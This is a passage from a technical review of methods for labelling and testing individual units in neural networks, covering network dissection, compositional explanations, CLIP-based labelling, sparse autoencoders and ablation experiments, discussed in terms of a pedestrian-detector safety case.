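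Networks trained to recognise scenes had more detectors than networks trained to recognise objects, perhaps because finding a stove helps a network identify a kitchen. Networks that learned without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture detectors and few object detectors. One that learned to colour in grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, since its inputs contained no colour. Bau and colleagues suspect that units come to represent whatever the training task requires. If they are right, a network trained to detect pedestrians will have an arm unit only if detecting arms helped it during training.

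A unit's label can also become wrong when the network is retrained. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an object classifier to recognise scenes, 139 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer kept their concept. Another unit, which had responded to white dogs, ended up responding to waterfalls.

### Mixing the units

A unit's label would mean little if random directions in the layer were just as easy to label. Earlier research had suggested they were, so Bau and colleagues tested this by mixing the units together.

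Two units are enough to show the idea. Let *a* be the activation of a wheel unit and *b* that of a sky unit, and replace them with two mixtures:

*r₁ = (a + b) / √2*

*r₂ = (b − a) / √2*

The first mixture is high for both wheels and sky, so neither label fits it well. But the mixtures still contain all the information, because the next layer can recover *a* as (*r₁* − *r₂*) / √2 and *b* as (*r₁* + *r₂*) / √2, which keeps the network's output the same. Geometrically, the mixing rotates the axes of the layer's space and leaves the points where they are.

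Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to all 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which reduced the number of distinct concepts with detectors by 80%. Partial rotations reduced it less. The rotation cannot lower accuracy if the next layer first reverses it. Zhou and colleagues showed that a network can also learn to use the rotated layer. When they retrained the layers above it from scratch, accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without.

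Training therefore tends to align concepts with single units, and a label is usually more than a chance match. Chance may still play a part, because even the rotated layer matched a fifth as many concepts as the original.

The experiment also shows that the number of labelled units doesn't measure how well a network performs. The original network and its rotated copy give the same output for every image, yet dissection finds five times as many concepts in one as in the other. One could therefore meet a safety requirement such as "the detector must contain an arm unit" while the other fails it. Concept heads avoid this problem. If *w* is the concept vector for the original layer and *Q* is the rotation, then *Qw* gives the same score in the rotated layer, because (*Qw*) · (*Qa*) = *w* · *a* for any activations *a*.

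Ordinary training choices may have a similar effect to the rotation. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but greatly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues guess that the rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes as it learns. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, had a smaller effect. Without it, the network had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors, and its accuracy was 49.2%. Different random starting weights made little difference to the counts.

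### The 2020 update

Three years later, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) replaced the hand-drawn masks with the output of a segmentation model, a network trained to outline things in images. This raised the number of concepts to 1,825, though many of the additions are just the top, bottom, left or right half of an object. The paper also raised the share of positions that count as active from 0.5% to 1%, but kept the 4% cut-off.

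They first examined VGG-16, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer matched 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The units two layers earlier matched fewer objects (28) and slightly more parts (25). The training labels named only scenes, such as "hangar" and "runway", but unit 150 responded to airplanes.

The second network was an image generator that turns random numbers into pictures of kitchens. A unit in a generator cannot detect anything, because it is active before the picture exists. Bau and colleagues therefore compared each unit's activation map with the objects that the segmentation model found in the finished picture. The best-matched layer was in the middle of the network, with units for 19 objects, 41 parts, one material and six colours. (They went on to switch labelled units off and on in both networks,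 which bears on condition 2.)

### How much a small overlap means

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, accepts that networks may learn human concepts but doubts that single units represent them. He requires two things of a unit that represents a concept: it must be active when the concept is present, and removing it must disrupt the concept's role in the network's predictions. He finds dissection's evidence for the first of these weak:

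- The best example units in the 2017 paper have an IoU of only about 0.3.
- The cut-off of 0.04 is very low and comes without an explanation.
- Even in ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of units pass it.
- Only about a quarter of the concepts in Broden match any unit, while as many as 37 units share the label "airplane".

The IoU cut-off of 0.04 is the same for every concept, but how good that score is depends on the concept's size. Suppose a concept fills 0.5% of all pixels, the same share as the unit's active regions. An IoU of 0.04 then means that less than 8% of the active area lies on the concept, so the unit is hardly a detector for it. But if the concept fills 12.5% of the pixels, 0.04 is the highest score any unit can get. The activation threshold limits the unit to marking 0.5% of the pixels, so it misses most of the concept even if every pixel it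 marks is correct.

The 8% is still about 15 times what chance would give, since a unit active at random positions would have only 0.5% of its active area on the concept. A unit with a small overlap can therefore still be selective. A real example is the airplane unit in VGG-16, which had an IoU of only 0.09. Bau and colleagues also tested it as a classifier on a different dataset, labeling an image as an airplane whenever the unit's peak activation passed a fixed value. Its accuracy, averaged over images with and without airplanes, was 85.6%. The masks used to measure overlap were also imperfect, since the segmentation model that produced them has a mean IoU of only 23.4% on objects.

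This counters the claim that low overlaps make the labels meaningless, but the units still aren't reliable enough to support a safety argument. If one image in a hundred showed an airplane and the airplane unit had the same error rate on images with and without airplanes, about 94% of its detections would be false. The generator's window unit was less accurate, at 78.2%, and the generator often drew large windows while that unit was inactive.

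Freiesleben's point about coverage is stronger, although the share of units that pass varies between networks. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) lists 833 matched units out of 2,048 (41%) in a layer of Inception-v3, another image classifier, but those units covered only 138 distinct concepts. An equal number of directions learned from the layer's activations covered up to 256. The layer evidently encodes many concepts that no single unit matches, which fits Fong and Vedaldi's finding that combinations of filters usually beat the best single filter. An engineer who needs a particular concept will probably not find a unit for it, and not finding one would be weak evidence that the network hasn't learned the concept.

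The 37 airplane units seem less of a problem, because Zhou and colleagues show that several detectors for the same object in one network can respond to different appearances of it.

### Longer labels

Some of the unlabelled units may respond to something that one word cannot capture. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) kept the IoU score but allowed labels that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". There are too many possible formulas to test them all, so the program starts from single concepts, adds one more at each step and keeps only the ten best formulas so far.

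For the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some increase was almost guaranteed, because searching more labels is unlikely to make the best match worse. Individual units give better evidence. Ordinary dissection labelled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula reached 0.17 and showed that the unit responds to sports fields in general, except football fields. Another unit got the label "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, a concept that Broden lacks.

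Units that are easy to explain do not always go with better accuracy. The scene classifier tended to be more accurate when its well-explained units were active, but Mu and Andreas found the opposite in a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Its best-explained units tracked shortcuts, such as how many words the two sentences share.

All these labels describe a unit only when it is most active, but the next layer receives its weaker activations too. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) therefore divides a unit's activations into ranges and finds a formula for each one.

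The step-by-step search can also miss the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed an algorithm that always finds the best formula up to a set length. It calculates an upper limit on the IoU that each partial formula could still reach and drops those that cannot lead to the best one. With Broden's overlapping labels, this took about an hour and a half per unit, roughly as long as the original search. The original search had missed the best formula for 9% of units in a ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet. The gains in IoU were tiny, from 0.073 to 0.077 on average for the affected ResNet units.

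Formulas with the same IoU can imply different things about a unit. For one unit, the older search gave "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. No image in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room, so this implication was untested. The new algorithm returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU without that implication. La Rosa and Gilpin still treat units with an IoU below 0.04 as uninterpretable.

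### Labels from outside Broden

Formulas do not help if the concept is missing from the dataset. In their survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) call dissection's need for a comprehensive set of labelled concepts a strong assumption. Later methods remove it in different ways.

MILAN, the method introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), writes a free description. Its developers showed people the regions that most activate each of 20,000 units and asked what the regions have in common. With three answers per unit, they trained one model to estimate how likely a person is to give a description *d* for a set of regions *E*, and another to estimate how likely *d* is for any unit at all. MILAN picks the description with the highest value of

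*log p(d | E) − λ · log p(d)*

where *λ* is 0.2. The second term penalises phrases that would suit almost any unit. This allows labels such as "splashes of water", which have no equivalent in Broden, and the descriptions agreed with people's own more closely than dissection's labels did. But MILAN can also misname things it hasn't learned about, and it described brass instruments as noodle dishes.

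*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels units without annotations. It uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to score how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each image in a large collection. It also records a unit's average activation on each image, then labels the unit with the word whose scores best match those activations across the collection. Labeling five layers of a ResNet takes about four minutes. On output units, whose true meaning is known, CLIP-Dissect found the exact label for 58% and network dissection for 44%. Because it averages activation over each image, CLIP-Dissect discards location. If arms and torsos appear in the same photographs, it has little basis for distinguishing an arm unit from a torso unit, whereas network dissection can compare the unit's activation map with the outline of each. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) adapts the approach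 to breast X-rays by replacing CLIP with a model trained on such images.

A second paper by La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, keeps the location of each concept in the image. The user supplies any list of concepts, and a segmentation model that accepts free text draws the masks. Scores were about as high as with hand-drawn masks, but for the strongest activations the two kinds of mask led to the same concepts only 56% of the time. Many of the differences were minor, such as that between "CD player" and "video player".

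They also showed that dissection can produce irrelevant labels when the images do not suit the network. A ResNet trained to tell bird species apart had never seen a pool table, but when they dissected it with a standard set of annotated scenes, it appeared to have units for "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328. That is higher than any of the example units Freiesleben criticised for their low overlap, yet the label is useless for understanding how the network recognises birds. A high IoU therefore shows only that a label fits a unit on the images used for the dissection. For a pedestrian detector, those images would have to be street scenes like the ones the car will encounter.

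*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these methods, generates its own images. A language model proposes a label, and an image generator draws five pictures of it. The method measures how strongly the unit responds and reports the result to the language model, which proposes another label. After ten rounds, the language model also suggests a more general concept that covers the best three. In one case the process moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting", which activated the unit more strongly. About a quarter of the concepts it found were missing from predefined vocabularies. However, the score is the unit's average activation on the generated pictures, so it selects the label that activates the unit most strongly, without measuring how often the unit is also active on real images unrelated to that label.

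## Tests of whether unit labels are correct

Network dissection labels a unit using the 0.5% of positions where the unit is most active, and most later labelling methods also start from the strongest activations. Such a label can be too broad or too narrow, or cover only one of several things that activate the unit.

Bau and colleagues asked people to check their labels. For each unit in an AlexNet trained on scenes, raters saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of them. Among units that people had already found interpretable, raters accepted 71% of the labels from network dissection in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first. They accepted 91% and 82% of labels written by people. However, the raters saw only regions that activate the unit strongly, so they could not have noticed if an "arm" unit didn't respond to some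 arms.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Suppose a test set has 10,000 street images, 1,000 of which show an arm. A unit labelled "arm" is active on 100 images, and 95 of those show an arm. Its precision, the share of active images that show an arm, is 95%. Its recall, the share of arm images that activate it, is only 9.5%. Perhaps the unit responds only to raised arms, which would make "arm" too broad a label.

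Another unit might be active on 4,000 images, including 950 of the 1,000 with arms. Its recall is 95%, but its precision is below 24%. It may respond to people in general, in which case the label "arm" is too narrow. Raters who see only the strongest activations would accept "arm" for the raised-arm unit, and they might well accept it for this unit too if the top images showed people waving. An engineer who used the raised-arm unit to check the rule about limbs and persons would miss nine out of ten images with an arm.

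Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give a smaller example. Six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a "pet" unit is active on just the first three. Four possible labels then score as follows:

| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
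| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Precision alone cannot separate "pet" from "animal", and recall alone cannot separate it from "dog" or "cat". (Oikarinen and colleagues use the two names the other way round, because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity. Here both terms describe the unit as a detector of the concept.)

### Scores that miss a wrong label

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two sanity checks for scores. They start with a unit's correct label and the list of inputs that contain the concept. In the missing labels test, they delete half the entries at random to imitate a label that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, they double the list by adding random inputs to imitate a label that is too broad. A usable score should fall in both tests.

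They tried 18 scores on units and linear heads from vision and language models. The table gives the share of cases in which a score fell by more than 0.001, for some of the 18:

| Score | Half the entries missing | Twice as many entries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | 98.7% | 0% |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
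| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Only five scores passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve. Oikarinen and colleagues tried two versions of AUC, and both failed. Precision scored zero, which is a problem for the field because people who rate the images that activate a unit most strongly are measuring precision, and Oikarinen and colleagues think this is perhaps the most common way to evaluate labels. Correlation also fails if half the sample comes from the strongest activations, a shortcut researchers often take with language models.

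Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a unit is active on exactly the 10 images out of 10,000 that show a wheelchair. If half of the entries for "wheelchair" are missing, the list doesn't match the unit's activity on 5 images. Accuracy then drops from 100% to 99.95%, while IoU drops from 1 to 0.5.

Dissection's own score, IoU, therefore does well on the two tests, although Oikarinen and colleagues regard them as a minimum. They also checked how consistently each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones for units whose concept is known, such as output units. Correlation reached 0.88 and IoU 0.81, where 1 is perfect. They suspect that IoU loses information by reducing every activation to on or off.

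They also advise testing a label on different data from the data that suggested it. Standard dissection instead labels each unit with the concept that has the highest IoU on Broden, then uses that same IoU as evidence for the label. With 256 units and 1,197 concepts, it chooses from more than 300,000 scores, and the highest ones will tend to be somewhat too high. Choosing labels on half the images and scoring them on the other half would be an easy correction.

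### Testing labels on generated images

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, test each proposed label on new images. They first discard units with no clear preference, defined as those whose strong activations are not much higher than their median. For each remaining unit, they crop the 20 images that activate it most to the active region and group similar crops. CLIP proposes two concepts per group, and an image generator draws pictures of each concept. The activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the unit above a level it exceeds on only 1% of real images.

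The images that most strongly activated unit 162 in ResNet-18 suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat" as labels. Pictures of curly coats activated the unit at a rate of 0.98, and pictures of beards at only 0.26. Many of the animals in the original images presumably had both features, so those images alone could not have shown which one the unit responded to.

For units in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, labels from network dissection had a mean activation rate of 45%, compared with up to 58% for CLIP-Dissect and 86% for Ji and colleagues. The 86% is inflated because Ji and colleagues compute it after discarding labels that score below the initial average. Without that step it is 73%, which still covers only the units that passed the filter. Network dissection's 45% is well above the rate of about 1% that might be expected for pictures unrelated to the unit, but more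 than half of the pictures of the named concept still failed to activate the unit strongly.

The activation rate is a form of recall, so it overrates labels that are too narrow. If unit 162 responds to any curly coat, pictures of poodles will still activate it at a high rate, and "poodle" will look like a correct label. Oikarinen and colleagues find the same bias in tests on generated images generally, because the prompt lists only some of what a picture contains. The raters in the 2017 study and the tests on generated images therefore err in opposite directions, and a label that passes both is much more credible than one that passes either alone.

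Generated pictures could be especially useful for the arm problem, since a generator can produce as many pictures of an arm sticking out from behind a van as the engineer wants. But the pictures have to look like the network's real inputs. On a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images, which the generator imitates badly, the activation rate of Ji and colleagues' labels was 75%, compared with 84% on ordinary scenes. Even on real images, small amounts of input noise can change a unit's label.

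### Readable units in untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons, it found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI research has the same problem. Several popular methods, including fitted heads, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives.

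*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) repeats its analysis of image networks on an untrained model. Simple properties such as colour predicted the untrained units' activations well, but after training the activations corresponded more closely to image content, including class labels.

How much a readable unit reveals about training depends on what it responds to. An airplane unit is good evidence that the network has learned something about airplanes, but a colour unit may depend little on training. Colour units made up more than half of the interpretable units in AlexNet's first layer. This matters for units labelled as arms, because a unit that responds to patches of skin colour would overlap with many annotated arms and might exist before the network is trained on any images of pedestrians. An engineer could check for this by dissecting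 the same network with its initial weights.

### Several concepts in one unit

Some units have no single correct label. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) recalls the most famous example, a unit in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. A label that names only the cats is too narrow, like the label "dog" for the pet unit, which lowers its precision.

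The leading explanation for polysemantic units has been superposition, the idea that a layer represents more concepts than it has units. Here is how three concepts could fit into two units, with each concept assigned a direction:

- wheel: (0.5, 0.87)
- dog: (0.5, −0.87)
- sky: (−1, 0)

If an image shows only a wheel, the two activations are 0.5 and 0.87. To detect "wheel", the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching component of the wheel direction and adds the results, which gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The same calculation for "dog" or "sky" gives −0.5, and the next layer can treat a negative value as meaning that the concept is absent. The next layer therefore gets all three concepts right from only two units. But the first unit has the same activation, 0.5, for wheels and for dogs, and dissection would label it with one or the other.

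The arrangement gives wrong readings when concepts occur together. If an image contains both a wheel and a dog, the activations add up to (1, 0), and both concepts read as 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together. Large layers have less interference, because a space with many dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones.

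A unit can also be polysemantic without superposition. In the rotation example, the unit that mixes wheel and sky responds to two unrelated things, even though the two units together represent only two concepts.

### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is common, single units are the wrong thing to label, and by 2023 the evidence seemed to suggest that it was common. Cammarata cites two results from language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, an Anthropic study of a small model, the median unit scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not even guess what it stood for. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of units interpretable by its most lenient measure.

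Many researchers switched to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to copy a layer's activations *a* by way of a much longer list of numbers *f*, called features:

*f = ReLU(W · a + b)*

*copy of a = V · f + c*

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts *W*, *V*, *b* and *c* so that the copy is accurate and only a few features are nonzero for any one input. In the example above, a good sparse autoencoder would find three features, one each for wheel, dog and sky. The median feature in *Towards Monosemanticity* scored 12 out of 14.

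Sparse autoencoder features need labels too, and an accurate label does not show that the network learned the concept. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted sparse autoencoders to several Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and to copies with randomised weights. They then had a larger language model describe each feature from the texts that activate it most. To score a description, the larger model used it to judge whether the words marked in other texts were the ones that activate the feature.

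In the largest model Heap and colleagues tested, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, though in smaller models the randomised versions scored lower. The control, in which every occurrence of a word gets a new random code, scored close to chance, so the method does need some regularity in its input. A randomised network still preserves which word it is reading. Its features were mostly active on one word or a few, which makes them easy to describe correctly. In the trained networks, features in later layers were active on a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, but the scores didn't reflect this difference. The study tested features rather than single units, but the same problem exists for both.

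Sparse autoencoders have other drawbacks. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that an autoencoder copies the network's activations imperfectly, leaving an error that nobody can interpret, and that its features can themselves be polysemantic. In a safety case, somebody would also have to justify the autoencoder's behaviour, because it is another trained model.

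### The return to single units in 2026

Arora and colleagues looked for circuits, small sets of units that are enough to perform a task. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, they studied how the model makes a verb agree with its subject. They ranked units by their estimated influence, kept the top ones and fixed all others at their average activation. With about 200 units kept, the model favored the correct verb form almost as strongly as the full network did. This circuit was about as small as the ones they built from sparse autoencoder features.

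Earlier comparisons had favoured the autoencoders partly because of where researchers measured activations. Each block of a language model computes its units' activations and then multiplies them by a matrix, which mixes them much as a rotation does. Measuring the activations before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

The labels in a small circuit can still be wrong. Arora and colleagues traced 257 units involved in answering which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas, picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, and sorted them into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states, so that label seems correct. The "Dallas" label fits less well, because one of the group's two units responds mainly to Houston and the other responds to various places in Texas.

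Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the strongest claim about units. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of units had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. The audits count positive and negative activations separately, as if each unit were two. They also allow a job to have small offshoots, such as a unit for "iy" that grew during training to cover "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata says the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. This matters a lot to anyone who needs exact labels, because weak activations are where one would see that a label is too broad or too narrow.

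*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), tests written descriptions of units in a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a unit's description, a judge model distinguished passages that activate the unit from random text with 95% accuracy. This is easier than distinguishing them from passages about related concepts. The descriptions were most precise for the strongest activations, which also had the most effect on the model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the parts of the model studied raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues accept that some units are genuinely polysemantic.

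The blog post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their units for each word or word fragment, but a larger number of them. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This does not contradict the 90% figure, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately, but the work of inspecting the units depends on their number rather than their share.

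*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) measures what units contribute to the output as well as what activates them. It finds that a unit contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The unit looks polysemantic from its inputs, but its effect is the same in both contexts. The automatic description of what activates it doesn't mention John. A label based on inputs can therefore miss a unit's effect on the output, and the 1% figure doesn't show that such labels are correct.

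Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, gives a reason why units might mix concepts less than other parts of a language model do. Each block adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which has to carry information from all the blocks. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the units, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.

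Little of this applies directly to a pedestrian detector, because Arora, Tigges, Shone and their colleagues all measured language models, whose units are not organised as maps of an image. Cammarata studied an image classifier, InceptionV1, whose last layer had been notorious for unreadable units. After changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, Cammarata found 99 to 100% of that layer's units easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable, though the smaller ones had coarser units, such as one for cars in general instead of one for each type.

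This is encouraging for engineers who can choose their network's architecture. It helps less with a detector that is already finished, and being easy to interpret is not the same as having measured precision or recall. The coarser units are also a concern, because a compact detector in a car might have a clean unit for "person" and none for "arm".

### Condition 1 for single units

A unit can meet condition 1, but a label from dissection or from the images that activate it most strongly is only a hypothesis. To support it, the engineer would need to measure precision and recall on street images not used to choose the label, including images of arms without torsos and torsos without arms. She should also compare the results with those from an untrained copy of the network.

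Testing a unit's label takes much the same labelled images as fitting a concept head, so the main advantage of single units, that they need no fitting, matters little here. The head will usually detect the concept better as well. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used selected units to detect harmful text. The units generally beat keyword search but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which fits Fong and Vedaldi's results for image networks.

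Unit labels are more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to ask about. An engineer would fit a head for "street light" only if they suspected that the detector relies on street lights, but dissection can find a street-light unit without anyone looking for it. The engineer can then fit a head for street lights and test whether the detector's decisions depend on them.

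## Experiments that remove or force concepts inside a network

An arm head can be accurate, and a unit's label can be correct, even if the network's decision doesn't depend on arms. To test condition 2, researchers therefore need to change something inside the network and measure the effect on the output. They can switch units off or force them on, shift the activations along a concept vector, or erase the concept from a whole layer.

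### A perfect head for an unused signal

Suppose one layer of a pedestrian detector produces just two numbers. The first is 1 if the image shows an arm, and the second is 1 if it shows a street light. The arm head reads the first number, while the rest of the detector reports a person whenever the second is 1.

| Image | Arm | Street light | Arm head | Detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian under a street light | 1 | 1 | arm | person |
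| Empty road, no light | 0 | 0 | no arm | no person |
| Pedestrian, no light | 1 | 0 | arm | no person |
| Street light, nobody there | 0 | 1 | no arm | person |

The head identifies arms correctly in all four images. If the test set contains only scenes like the first two, the detector is also always correct, and the results show no sign of a problem. But setting the arm number to 0 never changes the detector's output, while setting the street-light number to 0 makes it miss the pedestrian under the light. The main advantage of intervening is that an engineer could discover this reliance on the street light from the first image alone, without first finding the scene in which the detector fails.

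### Switching off single units

Switching a unit off, or ablating it, usually means setting its activation to zero for every image. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to test whether networks depend most on their most specialised units. They measured specialisation as class selectivity:

*selectivity = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)*

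Here *m₁* is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and *m₂* is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, and one that is active only on cats scores 1.

A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much damage ablating it caused. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095. In a network that sorts photographs into the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 dataset, it was −0.428, so ablating the more selective units tended to do less damage. These results seem to count against network dissection, which finds units with a recognisable speciality, although Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity only for the network's output classes, not for features such as wheels or arms.

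In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment but measured accuracy on each class separately. They took an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene and removed one unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, although picking the worst of 365 classes probably exaggerates this a little. When they removed the ten units that matter most to a class, its accuracy fell by more than 40 points on average, while removing random units made almost no difference.

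Zhou and colleagues also found that removing class-selective units does less damage to overall accuracy but more damage to the class each unit affects most. A 23-point drop in one class out of 365 lowers average accuracy by only 0.06 points, so the loss barely shows in the average. Removing units that match a visual concept well also tended to hurt some class more, though the relationship was weaker than for class selectivity.

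This explanation works well for networks with hundreds of classes but less well for CIFAR-10, which has ten. There, a 23-point loss in one class would lower the average by 2.3 points, which is hard to overlook. A pedestrian detector also has only a few classes.

Redundancy may account for some of the rest. Suppose two units respond to arms, and the next layer uses whichever activation is larger. Removing either unit changes nothing, but removing both eliminates the arm signal. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) warns that single-unit ablation can mislead for this reason. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a study that confirmed the results of Morcos and colleagues when it removed units one at a time, but found selectivity mildly beneficial when it removed several together. Training with dropout may encourage this redundancy, because the network has to work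 while random units are missing.

### Removing the units behind one scene

In their 2020 dissection paper, Bau and colleagues therefore removed groups of units and tested the network on new images. For each scene class, they chose the groups by ranking the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 by how much removing each one lowered accuracy on that class in the training images. The four most important units for "ski resort" were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree.

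When those four were removed, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. The table shows the results of removing larger groups. Guessing would score 50% in the middle column and 0.27% in the last.

| Units removed | Ski resort or not | All 365 scenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

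The ski resort result held across other classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by just 3.6 points. Units that were important to many classes tended to match their labels best.

Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, argue that units that are active when a concept is present need not share its causal role. Their example is a bird classifier whose predictions barely change when someone removes the unit that supposedly represents wings. The results for ski resorts and waterfalls show that this mismatch isn't universal, though it may well hold for many single units.

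A more serious limitation is that Bau and colleagues selected units by importance and read the labels afterwards. This shows that the important units have plausible labels, but not that a unit labelled "snow" matters *because* of snow, since ablation removes everything the unit carries, including weaker activations that the label doesn't describe. An engineer with a safety requirement would also have to start from a label, such as "arm", and measure the effect of removing the units that have it.

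Bau and colleagues also tested these units on images altered to fool the network. They changed a photograph of a ski resort imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a bedroom. Activations fell in the units for snow, mountain, house and tree, and rose in the units for beds, heads and sofas at places where the image contained none of these. Over 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those important to the original class or the false one. This supports the view that the network's decisions depend on these units, but it also means that the units' labels are wrong on attacked images.

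### Adding doors and removing trees

Image generators allow a more direct test, because one can see whether an object has appeared or disappeared. In *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), the researchers forced a set of units on, by setting them to a fixed high value, and off, by setting them to zero. A segmentation model then measured how much of each picture showed the object. The average causal effect is the difference:

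*effect = E[s(units on)] − E[s(units off)]*

Here *s* is 1 at a pixel that shows the object and 0 elsewhere, and *E* is the average over pictures and positions. To compare rare objects with common ones, they divided the effect by the object's usual share of the picture. There are far too many possible sets of units to try them all, so they gave each unit a setting between 0 and 1 and used an optimiser to find the settings with the greatest effect, with a penalty for using many units.

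The 2020 paper removed the 20 units that best matched trees from one layer of a network that generates church scenes. Tree pixels fell by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures, while the buildings remained. Where a tree had covered part of a church, the generator filled in walls and windows. Forcing 20 door units on at a chosen spot added a door whose size and style suited the building.

Some interventions also failed. In a generator of conference rooms, switching off 20 units removed most people, curtains and windows, but tables and chairs only shrank or became sparser. In a generator of bedrooms, windows were as hard to remove as those tables and chairs. Bau and colleagues suspect that a generator can hardly leave out objects that define a type of room. Forcing on the units that added doors elsewhere almost never added one in the sky or on a tree. Later layers suppressed the signal, and Bau and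 colleagues could not explain how.

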